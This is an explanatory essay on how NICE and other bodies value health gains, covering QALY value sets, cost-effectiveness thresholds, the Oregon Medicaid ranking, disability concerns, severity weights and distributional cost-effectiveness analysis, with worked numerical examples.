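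The British public may have partly changed its mind about what matters. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* says that people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but adds that the questionnaire and the statistical methods changed too. It doesn't say how much of the shift each of these explains. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, notes that time trade-off asks people about their own lives. When researchers ask instead how a health system should treat people near the end of life, many put better quality ahead of more time, while the new values push in the opposite direction.

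NICE cautioned that the 59% came from only 11 ICERs, and that the QALY gains in this group were mostly so small that a modest price cut could bring the ICER back down. Based on its confidential price data, it expected no significant harm to patients' access. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values. The association had run its own test on 71 appraisals and thought some patients could lose access to medicines. Drug companies have an interest in saying so, but nobody disputes the direction of the effect.

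A program that ranked treatments by QALYs per pound would have moved cancer drugs up its list and migraine drugs down as soon as someone loaded the new value set, even though no patient's prognosis and no weight in the objective function had changed. Because changing the measure changes the priorities, a value set needs the same scrutiny as a weight.

### What the threshold stands for

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the … cost-effectiveness threshold*, define the threshold as the extra cost that makes the health service lose one QALY elsewhere, which researchers can try to measure. They compared death rates across local areas of England that spent different amounts on 23 categories of care, then converted the differences into QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY at 2008 spending, with an 89% probability that the true figure was below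 £20,000. The UK health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments, according to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*.

NICE's range was already higher than that, and in April 2026 it rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. Ministers made this decision and had to give themselves the power to do so. DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025) sets out that power, which took effect on 24 March 2026. NICE (2025) expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines a year. The new range doesn't apply retrospectively to medicines NICE has rejected, and treatments for ultra-rare diseases keep their own range of £100,000 to £300,000.

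The rise was part of a trade deal in which the UK agreed to pay more for new drugs in return for at least three years of tariff-free medicine exports to the United States. Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, report that spending on new medicines is due to rise from 0.3% of GDP to at least 0.6% by 2036, and that companies will pay smaller rebates to the NHS. They put the extra cost to the English NHS at £44.7 billion by the end of 2036, and estimate that there will be 229,000 excess deaths if that money comes out of other care.

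The government disputes the calculation and told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal takes no essential funding from frontline services. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects in more detail that the estimate gives no health value to the medicines the money will buy and assumes the NHS would cut services of average value, when it might cut the least useful ones. The reply also applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, a figure it doesn't endorse either.

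The omission of benefits is a real weakness in the 229,000 figure, but the pay comparison is weaker than it seems. Spending on salaries also has an opportunity cost, but failing to count it is no reason to ignore the opportunity cost of spending on drugs. If most of the deal's money goes on higher prices for drugs the NHS would have bought anyway, as Cross and colleagues argue, the missing benefits may be fairly small. Neither side can yet measure how much sooner the deal will bring new drugs to British patients.

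Whether a new drug produces a net health gain depends heavily on how much the NHS would otherwise spend to produce a QALY. The University of York's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* (2024) reports that new drugs in England produced 3.75 million QALYs between 2000 and 2020 for £75 billion, and that existing services could have produced about 5 million for the same money. That is £20,000 per QALY for the drugs and about £15,000 for existing services. If the NHS actually spends £20,000 per QALY at the margin, the drugs broke even.

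The running example is just as sensitive. Each of its three invented treatments costs an extra £30,000. Treatment A adds 1.5 QALYs, B adds 1.0 and C adds 1.2.

| Threshold | QALYs displaced | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| £20,000 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| £25,000 | 1.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

A only breaks even at the bottom of NICE's old range. It shows a clear net benefit at the bottom of the new range, although it is no more effective than before. On the health department's own figure, all three produce a net loss of health.

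OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* suggests that elected ministers are the right people to control the threshold, and that it should reflect wider aims such as attracting innovation and supporting economic growth. That is a coherent view of what a country should pay for medicines, but a threshold that ministers choose for those reasons no longer measures displaced health. A designer can avoid the confusion by using two numbers. The objective would subtract displaced health at the best available estimate, say £15,000 per QALY, and a separate, visible rule would limit how much net health the system may give up for industry or trade.

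### Oregon's first list

Oregon tried ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness alone, but its officials rejected the result before it affected any patients. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. It set up a commission to rank about 1,600 condition-treatment pairs. The commission asked about 1,000 residents by telephone how bad various symptoms and limitations would be, and asked doctors what each treatment achieved. It then divided each treatment's cost by its benefit, calculated as the improvement in quality of life multiplied by the number of years it would last.

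The draft list of May 1990 ranked capping an exposed tooth one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if untreated. It also ranked splints for a painful jaw just above removing an inflamed appendix. The physician David Hadorn published the figures behind these rankings in 1991. A tooth cap cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years, while surgery for ectopic pregnancy cost about $4,000 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both come to just under $120 per QALY.

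Poor data were partly to blame. David Eddy, another physician who wrote about the list, argued that the commission's estimates were too crude to test cost-effectiveness analysis fairly. Hadorn thought the problem was more basic, because people feel a duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger and a cost-effectiveness ratio leaves that duty out. Hadorn seems closer to the truth. Better data would have moved individual treatments up or down the list, but by the commission's numbers, $4,000 spent on tooth caps would have produced about as many QALYs as the surgery by helping 105 people a little. If the ratio is the only test, some cheap, minor treatment will always tie with a life-saving one.

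The commission started again, sorting treatments into 17 categories. It ranked care that prevents death and restores full health highest, then moved individual entries by hand where the order still looked wrong. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, saying the telephone survey had built in prejudice about life with a disability. Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings, and the federal government approved the plan in 1993.

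### Extra years for disabled people

The federal complaint resembles Persad and colleagues' objection that QALYs give less weight to extra years lived with a disability. Suppose one person has a utility of 0.6 and another 0.85. If both need the same life-saving drug and there is only enough for one, a program that maximises QALYs will choose the second person. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, since the first person has the bad luck of a disability and then a lower chance of treatment because of it.

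Defenders of the QALY answer that it favours people with a condition when a treatment improves quality of life, because someone at 0.6 has more room to gain. They can also point out that the low ratings come from the general public, and that people who live with a condition often rate it higher. Using patients' own ratings only partly helps, because on a single scale, raising the value of living with a condition lowers the value of relieving it. If the rating goes from 0.6 to 0.9, keeping the person alive counts for more, but curing the condition gains 0.1 a year instead of 0.4. The new British value set has the same effect on severe states, to a lesser degree.

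Two alternatives to the QALY value added years separately from quality of life. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, reports the equal value of life years gained alongside the QALY. This measure counts every added year at about 0.85, roughly the population average, whatever the patient's health. It counts improvements in quality only during the years the patient would have lived anyway. Health years in total, which the economists Basu, Carlson and Veenstra proposed in 2020, counts every added year as 1 and adds improvements in quality over the whole longer life.

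Suppose a patient can expect five years at 0.6. One drug adds ten years and another raises quality of life to 0.8. Without discounting, the three measures give:

| Outcome | QALYs | Equal value of life years gained | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only (15 years at 0.6) | 6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Better life only (5 years at 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both drugs (15 years at 0.8) | 9 | 9.5 | 13 |
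| Ten added years for someone at 0.85 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 10 |

Both alternatives give the disabled patient's ten years the same value as anyone else's, but equal value largely ignores the quality of the added years. Living them at a quality of 0.8 instead of 0.6 should be worth 2 QALYs, but it adds nothing to the score.

Equal value and health years in total can also give totals that depend on the order in which the drugs arrive, which matters more in a program than in a committee. If the life-extending drug comes first, equal value gives it 8.5 and then gives the second drug 3 for improving all 15 years, for a total of 11.5 instead of the 9.5 in the table. In the reverse order, health years in total gives 1 and then 10, for a total of 11 instead of 13. QALYs come to 9 in either order. A system that adds up gains from one decision to the next could therefore report different totals for patients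 who end up in the same health.

American law restricts the use of QALYs but does not ban them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but Medicare may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. A rule issued by the federal health department in May 2024 bars organisations that take its money, including most hospitals and the state Medicaid programmes, from denying or limiting someone's care by using a measure or tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The House of Representatives passed a wider ban in February 2024, but it lapsed without a Senate vote.

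The 2024 rule constrains whatever produces the score, including software. A hospital could still rank patients by how much a treatment would improve their quality of life, and researchers can still calculate QALYs. The safer design is to remove the patient's disability from the value of added years before anything else enters the score. Keeping the discount and adding a bonus for disabled patients would be risky because other terms could outweigh the bonus.

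## Giving extra weight to the severely ill

Treatment B came last in the running example because the objective didn't account for how ill patients were before treatment. Some countries correct for this by counting a QALY for more, or paying more for it, when it goes to someone severely ill. The philosophical case for helping the worse off first doesn't determine how much extra weight their QALYs should get. A program needs a number for that weight and another for how ill a group of patients is.

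### Two measures of severity

Both measures in common use look at the rest of a patient's life. Let Qh be the QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect, and Qc the QALYs that patients can expect under current care. Then:

absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc

proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) ÷ Qh

B's patients can expect 0.4 QALYs instead of 10, so their absolute shortfall is 9.6 QALYs and their proportional shortfall is 96%. C's patients can expect 5.5 QALYs instead of 18, so their shortfalls are 12.5 QALYs and 69%. C's patients are worse off on the absolute measure and B's on the proportional one.

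Countries differ in whether they use absolute or proportional shortfall, according to *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024). Norway uses absolute shortfall. An official committee there proposed six severity classes, with the acceptable price of a QALY rising from 275,000 kroner in the lowest class to 825,000 in the highest, which covers patients who lose more than 20 QALYs. The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall and accepts up to €20,000 per QALY when patients lose 11–40% of their remaining health, €50,000 at 41–70% and €80,000 above that. England uses both measures.

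*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) points out that neither measure counts past health. Neither can therefore stand in for a fair-innings rule.

NICE also discounts the shortfall at 3.5% a year, which affects some illnesses much more than others. Suppose two 20-year-olds could each have expected 60 more years in full health. If one will die 30 years early and the other will live all 60 years at half of full health, each loses 30 QALYs. After discounting, the first loses about 6.8 QALYs and the second about 12.9, because the early death takes away only distant years. Only the second gets extra weight under NICE's rule. Hayes and colleagues object that it makes little sense to favour people for losing a lot of future health while shrinking the losses that lie furthest ahead. They accept that NICE had a practical reason, since the past appraisals it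 worked from reported discounted QALYs.

### NICE's weights

NICE turns the two shortfalls into a severity weight, which it calls the severity modifier:

| Severity weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 85% | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to just under 95% | 12 to just under 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

If the two measures point to different weights, the higher one applies. The weight multiplies the QALYs gained, so the objective becomes:

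weighted net health benefit = (severity weight × QALYs gained) − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

At £25,000 per QALY, each of the three treatments still displaces 1.2 QALYs.

| Treatment | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Severity weight | Weighted QALYs gained | Weighted net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15% | 1 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| B | 9.6 | 96% | 1.7 | 1.7 | +0.5 |
| C | 12.5 | 69% | 1.2 | 1.44 | +0.24 |

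The weight moves B from last to first, even though B still displaces more health than it gains. The displaced QALYs get no extra weight, although some of the people who lose them may be severely ill too. NICE can't weight those losses because it doesn't know who bears them.

Severity works here as a multiplier on benefit, so a patient whom the treatment can't help scores zero even with a weight of 1.7. If severity were a separate reward term added to health gain, very ill patients would score highly even when the treatment couldn't help them.

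Norway and the Netherlands raise the threshold instead of weighting the QALYs. For a yes-or-no decision on one treatment, the two methods give the same result, because a weight of 1.7 at £25,000 per QALY has the same effect as a threshold of £42,500. But they can rank treatments differently. With a threshold of £42,500, B's net benefit is 1 − (30,000 ÷ 42,500), or about 0.29, just below A's 0.3. With the weight, B scores 0.5 and ranks first. This difference matters for a program that ranks treatments, though not for an agency that judges them one at a time.

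### What happens at a cut-off

Suppose a new estimate shows that B's patients can expect 0.51 QALYs under current care, not 0.4. Their proportional shortfall drops from 96% to 94.9%, and their weight from 1.7 to 1.2. B is now worth 1.2 weighted QALYs, less than A's 1.5 and C's 1.44, so it goes from first to last. B would have stayed first at exactly 0.5 QALYs, which is less than four days of full health below the new estimate.

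Something similar happens to real drugs. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, recalculated 57 past decisions with the new value set for quality of life. Only two changed weight, both from 1.7 to 1.2. The proportional shortfall for regorafenib, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, fell from 0.953 to 0.948. The absolute shortfall for nusinersen, which treats a rare inherited muscle-wasting disease, fell from 18.6 QALYs to 14.8. A drop from 1.7 to 1.2 cuts a drug's weighted benefit by 29%, so the highest price the NHS would accept also falls sharply.

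Companies therefore have good reason to argue about the inputs, because modelling current care as worse can increase both the QALYs a drug gains and the weight given to them. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*, by the consultancy Lumanity, examined 41 appraisals in which companies claimed the modifier and found that the independent assessors disagreed at least partly in 15. According to Wailoo's guide, committees are expected to use judgement when an estimate falls close to a cut-off. A program will treat 94.9% as below a 95% cut-off unless its designer makes allowance for such cases.

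A continuous weight removes the jump. Suppose the weight rose in a straight line from 1 to 1.7 as proportional shortfall went from 85% to 95%, or as QALYs lost went from 12 to 18. If the QALYs B's patients can expect under current care rise from 0.4 to 0.51, their weight falls from 1.7 to 1.69 and B stays first. B would fall behind A only if its patients could expect about 0.79 QALYs. Near that point the two treatments have almost the same score, so a small error that puts them in the wrong order matters little by the objective's measure.

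This slope would give some patients more weight than NICE's steps do and others less. Someone who has lost 90% of their remaining health would get 1.35 instead of 1.2, while someone who has lost 86% would get 1.07 instead of 1.2. A designer would have to recalculate the total cost before adopting it. But slopes are practical, and NICE already uses one for ultra-rare diseases, where the weight depends on the size of the gain and not on severity. That weight rises evenly from 1 for a gain of 10 QALYs to 3 for a gain of 30, so a gain of 20 counts double.

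### Where 1.2 and 1.7 came from

NICE derived its weights from the cost of an older rule, not from an estimate of how much more a severely ill person's QALY matters. Until 2022, it gave a weight of about 1.7 to drugs that extended life by at least three months for people expected to live less than two years. Most of these drugs were for advanced cancer. NICE wanted to help a wider range of severely ill people, but its *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) explains that NICE can't adopt a method that raises spending unless the government's health department agrees. NICE therefore chose cut-offs and weights that would keep the average weight per decision about the same.

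The arithmetic is simple. In a set of 464 decisions from 2009 to 2021, 17.5% met the end-of-life criteria, which gave an average weight of 1.122. Under the new rule, 62.5% of the same decisions would have had a weight of 1, 29.3% a weight of 1.2 and 8.2% a weight of 1.7:

(0.625 × 1) + (0.293 × 1.2) + (0.082 × 1.7) = 1.116

Many other weights would have passed this test. For example, a single weight of 1.31 for every qualifying condition would also have averaged 1.116. Matching the old budget restricts how much extra weight NICE can give, but it doesn't determine how to divide it between the severely and the very severely ill.

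In *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues tested whether the plan had worked by comparing those 464 decisions with 91 made under the new rule up to mid-2024. The newer decisions had an average weight of 1.125, which was not statistically significantly different from 1.116, and they concluded that the change had been approximately cost-neutral. NICE paid for the study and employs four of its six authors, but outsiders could hardly have done it because it relied on confidential appraisal documents.

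"Cost-neutral" is a generous description of this result. The average counts a drug for 50 patients the same as a drug for 50,000, so it is a poor guide to total spending. The newer sample is also small, and NICE's review estimated that detecting a difference of 0.05 in the average weight would take more than 400 new decisions. NICE staff also judged that the old end-of-life rule would have given the 91 newer decisions an average weight of 1.169, which would make the new rule stricter for the drugs that have actually come up for decision. They thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low.

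The drug industry's trade association counts each appraisal topic once, even if it led to several decisions. Counting this way, NICE calculates that the average weight fell from 1.157 under the old rule to 1.102 under the new one. NICE replies that it designed the weights by counting decisions and should test them in the same way. Counting decisions is a fair way to check whether the rule works as designed, but it doesn't show which count is closer to what the NHS spends.

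The new rule spread the extra weight more widely. NICE applied it in 35% of decisions, compared with 18% under the old rule, and the newly eligible conditions included cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D. Late-stage cancer drugs generally got less weight than before. Of 22 decisions that would probably have met the end-of-life criteria, seven got a weight of 1.7, 14 got 1.2 and one got no extra weight. NICE still recommended the treatment in 20 of the 22.

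NICE monitors the average and will investigate if it stays below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. A program could also reset the weights automatically to hold the average steady. The severely ill would then get less weight in any year when more of them needed treatment, so a patient's priority would depend on who else was ill. NICE's fixed weights avoid this but allow the average to drift.

### How age gets in

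NICE's rule never mentions age, but Qh depends on it because older people have fewer years left. The table shows how much of their remaining health patients must lose to qualify for each weight.

| QALYs the general population can expect (discounted) | Loss needed for a weight of 1.2 | Loss needed for a weight of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 60% | 90% |
| 16 | 75% | 95% |
| 12 | 85% | 95% |
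| 8 | 85% | 95% |

The first row roughly corresponds to a five-year-old. The fourth corresponds to a 62-year-old under the old value set and to someone slightly older under the new one. A young child can qualify for extra weight after losing half of their future health, while someone in their late sixties has to lose 85% of theirs.

Hayes and colleagues say that NICE uses both measures to avoid disadvantaging either the old or the young, because absolute shortfall tends to favour younger patients and proportional shortfall older ones. But taking the higher of the two weights doesn't balance these effects. Patients of any age can qualify by losing 85% of their remaining quality-adjusted life expectancy, and until their early sixties they can also qualify through absolute shortfall, which is easier.

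In the 555 decisions, every group that lost more than 18 QALYs had a starting age under 20. The link with age is weaker for smaller losses. Average absolute shortfall barely changes between the ages of 40 and 60, and average proportional shortfall peaks just after 60, mostly because NICE appraises many drugs for cancers that are common at that age. Still, the rule gives children some of the priority that a fair-innings principle would give them, without anyone having had to defend an explicit weight for age.

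Deleting patients' ages from the final score wouldn't remove this effect, because Qh already depends on age and sex. NICE calculates one shortfall for a patient group from its average age and its mix of men and women, but a hospital program might score people individually. Wailoo's guide puts Qh under the new value set at 12.49 for men aged 62 and 13.10 for women of the same age. If a man and a woman of that age both have 0.64 QALYs left under current care, his proportional shortfall is 94.9% and hers is 95.1%, so he gets a weight of 1.2 and she gets 1.7.

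Qh is not adjusted for income. People in poorer groups die younger on average, so comparing them with the whole population makes their diseases look more severe than they are. Wailoo considers this limitation acceptable for now, but warns that it would need attention if NICE introduced separate weights for social groups.

### What the public thinks

If NICE's weights reflect an old budget, they may not match what people want. Hayes and colleagues tested this with an online survey, analysing 990 complete responses from adults in England and Wales. The drug industry's trade association commissioned and paid for the survey. Respondents first said what share of future health a 40-year-old would have to lose to count as severely ill. The average answer was 48%, rising to about 64% for "very severe". NICE's cut-offs are 85% and 95%.

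The survey then measured weights by person trade-off. Respondents saw two groups of 100 patients, one that would lose 20% of its future health and one that would lose more, and chose which to treat. Each patient would gain the same amount from treatment. The survey increased the number of patients in the group they had turned down until they found treating either group equally good. If treating 150 of the less ill seemed as good as treating 100 of the more ill, the more ill received a weight of 1.5.

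| Proportional shortfall | Median weight in the survey | Mean weight in the survey | NICE's weight on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

In the running example, A comes first without weights and B comes first with NICE's weights, but the survey's median weights would put C first. C's patients have lost 69%, so C would be worth 1.2 × 1.75 = 2.1 weighted QALYs, ahead of B at 1.61 and A at 1.5.

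The survey is good evidence that public concern starts well below an 85% loss, but much weaker evidence for any particular weight. The means are far above the medians because some people gave extreme answers. The order of the questions also affected the answers. When an early version started with the mildest comparison, many respondents reached the maximum weight at fairly moderate levels of illness, so the final version started with the most severe. Hayes and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which estimates of the weight ranged from below 1 to more than 100, depending partly on the method.

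All the trade-off questions were about 45-year-olds, so the answers can't separate absolute from proportional shortfall or show how the weight should change with age. The shortfalls were undiscounted, so the absolute figures can't be compared with NICE's. Graduates made up 61% of the sample, compared with about a third of the population. The journal version, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026), calls for more research on other ages and on discounting before anyone treats the interpretation as confirmed.

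Adopting the survey's weights would also work much like a general rise in the threshold, because the typical new drug would get a weight of about 1.75. In the 91 recent decisions that Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues studied, the average proportional shortfall was 64%, which respondents would have called very severe. The change would benefit the survey's sponsors and harm patients whose care the NHS cut to pay for it. A designer who wanted the survey's pattern of priorities without the extra spending would have to lower the basic threshold at the same time.

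NICE commissioned a public dialogue in the summer of 2025. The organisers recruited 30 people for four workshops totalling ten hours, and 23 attended all four. Many participants accepted from the start that severe illness deserved extra weight. Hardly any knew that funding new treatments means the NHS provides less of other care, and many became more cautious once they learned this. Participants found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary, and some asked why NICE didn't use a sliding scale. They disagreed about whether the rule should be more generous and whether age should count.

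The participants also scored four treatments by priority. The treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, which had a severity weight of 1.7, scored highest, but the most common reason was that it would help very young children. A pancreatic cancer drug with a weight of 1.2 scored lowest because it added only two months of life and most of its patients were over 70. An asthma treatment with no extra weight scored fairly well because so many people have asthma. The group was too small to show NICE what the weights should be, but its scores do show that people who say they are prioritising severity may be responding to age, the size of the benefit or the number of patients. This is a problem for anyone fitting a severity weight to their choices.

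NICE has left the modifier unchanged for now and recommended a larger study to test whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values. The main phase began in January 2026, and NICE expects a final report by the end of 2027 (*Questions from the public*, 2026). Unlike the 2024 survey, the study isn't funded by industry, and its sample should be larger and more representative. But it doesn't cover how much the NHS spends on medicines (*Questions from the public*, 2025). Even with a precise public weight, ministers would still have to decide whether to fund it with new money or by paying less for everyone else's QALYs.

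## Accounting for inequality between social groups

NICE's severity weight compares patients with the average person of their age and sex, without accounting for how long and how healthily people in their social group usually live. A person in the most deprived fifth of English areas can expect 11.87 fewer QALYs over a lifetime than a person in the least deprived fifth, according to an estimate cited in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* by McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019). A program that maximises total health gives that gap no weight, and will widen it whenever better-off people are easier to reach or treat.

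Economists study these effects with distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA), which shows how costs and health gains are distributed across social groups. They can give the results to a committee as they are, or combine total health and equality into a single score.

### From a treatment to a distribution

In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015) explain the method using England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts a home test to people aged 60 to 74. They compared no screening, ordinary screening, and two ways of persuading more people to return the test. A basic reminder to everyone cost £3.50 per person and was assumed to raise take-up by six percentage points. An enhanced letter cost £7 per person and was assumed to raise it by 12 points, but went only to people in the most deprived areas and in areas with the most residents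 from the Indian subcontinent.

Analysts start with baseline health, the QALYs that people in each group can expect over a lifetime if nothing changes. In this case, it ranged from about 60 for men in the most deprived areas to about 75 for women in the least deprived. The baseline has to cover the whole population because anyone might lose the care that a new programme displaces.

Next they estimate who gains, which depends on who gets the disease, who takes up the offer and how well treatment works in each group. Take-up accounted for most of the difference here. Outside the areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent, 66% of men in the least deprived fifth returned the test, compared with 42% in the most deprived fifth.

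Asaria and colleagues then estimated who loses health when screening displaces other care. Ordinary screening for a million people cost £72 million over their lifetimes, which displaced 3,600 QALYs at £20,000 per QALY. They divided this loss equally across the population, so a group with 10% of the people lost 360 QALYs. They describe the equal split as convenient and say no evidence supports it.

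Analysts subtract the losses from the gains and add the result to the baseline to get the new distribution. Before measuring how unequal it is, they must decide which differences are unfair. They might, for example, accept that women live longer than men and remove that difference from the figures. The enhanced letter came out ahead only when Asaria and colleagues treated differences linked to deprivation as unfair.

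Screening improved health in every group but widened the gap between the healthiest and least healthy fifths of the population from 10.99 to 11.03 QALYs, because better-off people were more likely to return the test. The basic reminder produced about 1,000 more QALYs per million people than the enhanced letter, but the enhanced letter left a smaller gap. Choosing between them requires deciding how much total health to give up for a smaller gap.

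### The Atkinson formula

The most common way to make that trade-off comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on income. It converts an unequal distribution into its equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of health that would be just as good overall if everybody had it:

EDE = [(h₁^(1−ε) + h₂^(1−ε) + … + hₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1 ÷ (1−ε))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the healthy life expectancies of n people, and ε (epsilon) is inequality aversion, which determines how much total health one would give up for a more equal distribution. At ε = 0 the EDE is the ordinary average. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so analysts use the geometric mean. As ε rises further, the EDE moves towards the healthy life expectancy of the worst-off person.

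If two groups of equal size expect 62 and 74 healthy years, the average is 68. The equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is 67.7 years when inequality aversion (ε) is 1, 67.1 when it is 3.5 and 65.4 when it is 10.95. Someone with an ε of 10.95 would accept a 2.6-year fall in average health if everyone then had the same amount.

Now suppose the health service can afford one of two programmes that cost the same. One adds 1.0 healthy year for each person in the better-off group, and the other adds 0.8 for each person in the worse-off group. For small changes, a year for the worse-off group counts (74 ÷ 62)^ε times as much as a year for the better-off group. The worse-off group's programme therefore wins when

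0.8 × (74 ÷ 62)^ε > 1

which happens once ε passes ln(1.25) ÷ ln(74 ÷ 62), or about 1.26. Working through the full formula moves that point by less than 0.01.

The square-root curve that illustrated priority for the worse off is the same idea with ε = 0.5. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (Hansen, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2026) shows which assumptions lead to curves of this family. The two main assumptions leave the choice of ε open. They are that shifting life-years from a longer-lived person to a shorter-lived one is an improvement, provided it doesn't reverse their positions, and that counting in months instead of years shouldn't change any ranking.

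A program can easily use the formula as its objective. When ε isn't 1, maximising the EDE is equivalent to maximising the sum of h^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε) over all people. The weights must apply to losses as well as gains, so the designer must at least assume which groups lose the displaced care.

The assumption about who bears the losses can change which option is best. When Asaria and colleagues shared the losses equally, the enhanced letter beat the basic reminder once ε passed 8. When they made the least healthy group bear all the losses, ordinary screening without reminders was best at ε = 7, and no screening was best at ε = 30. When the healthiest group bore them all, the enhanced letter was best at ε = 7.

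### How far the estimates spread

Researchers usually estimate ε by asking the public to choose between imaginary programmes. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* by Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), programme A always gave the richest fifth of people seven more healthy years and the poorest fifth three. Programme B gave the richest fifth three and, in the first question, the poorest fifth eight. The eight then fell step by step to two, and the point at which a person switched from B to A determined their ε. The median ε was 9.1, compared with 10.95 in an earlier English survey that used the same kind of question, *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*.

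Other sources give very different values. McNamara and colleagues reviewed 15 British studies. Those that estimated ε found values from 5.76 to 28.9, while two studies found no aversion to inequality. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* reports a range of 0.5 to 3.0 from earlier literature and notes that the United States has no established value. A 2024 British estimate is 3.5. The table applies each value to the two groups with 62 and 74 healthy years.

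| Estimate | ε | Value of a year for the worse-off group (better-off group = 1) | Gain for the worse-off group that matches one year for the better-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in earlier literature, for US use | 0.5–3.0 | 1.1–1.7 | 11 to 7 months |
| British estimate, 2024 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 months |
| British study that didn't call the groups rich or poor | 5.76–7.63 | 2.8–3.9 | 4.3 to 3.1 months |
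| American survey | 9.1 | 5.0 | 2.4 months |
| English survey | 10.95 | 6.9 | 1.7 months |
| Interviews with 130 people in York | 28.9 | 166 | 2 days |

The York respondents' answers were less extreme than the figure derived from them suggests. They compared life expectancies of 73 and 78, and valued a gain for the worse-off group at roughly seven to ten times a gain for the better-off. The English and American respondents also gave a weight of about seven, although their surveys described gaps of 12 and 14 years. People seem to give a similar answer whatever the gap, and the formula turns that answer into a high ε when the gap is small. It is therefore risky to apply an ε estimated at one gap to another.

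People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. McNamara and colleagues describe a study that asked directly whether a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 should get treatment before a rich person with a life expectancy of 85. Only 8% said yes, and the rest would have treated them equally. In NICE's own Citizens Council, a panel of 26 people, 60% wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, yet 83% also agreed that NICE should put resources where they would do most for the whole population.

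A median can also represent the views of very few people. Only 440 of the 965 Americans gave answers consistent enough to use. Of those, 132 chose programme A every time and 154 chose B every time, while only 35 gave the pattern that corresponds to the median of 9.1. In the last question, A gave the poorest fifth three years and the richest seven, while B gave them two and three, so everyone who chose B preferred a smaller gap to better health for both groups. No value of ε reproduces that choice, because the Atkinson formula never counts a loss for everybody as an improvement. Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have given the same answer throughout to save effort. Opinion in the English survey was less polarised, with about half the respondents in the middle category, giving the poor extra weight within limits.

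Most of the British estimates would favour the worse-off group in the worked example, where the switching point is 1.26. The American range of 0.5 to 3.0 includes values on both sides of that point. For the bowel cancer reminders, where the switching point is 8, the English survey's estimate of 10.95 supports the enhanced letter and the newer estimate of 3.5 supports the basic one. Analysts can avoid relying on a single estimate by reporting results at several values of ε, as *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* does. They can also calculate the switching point first and then check which estimates fall above or below it.

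### Why NICE refused the weights

In May 2025 NICE accepted distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) as supporting evidence. Under NICE's *Support document* (2025), a company can show the QALYs gained and displaced in each fifth of the population, ranked by how deprived their area is, but it may not weight those QALYs according to who gets them, which excludes the Atkinson formula. If a committee finds a substantial effect on inequality, it can accept a higher cost per QALY than usual. NICE's *Modular update* requires the committee to consider the care that other patients lose and to explain its reasoning, and forbids it to recommend a treatment for some social groups only.

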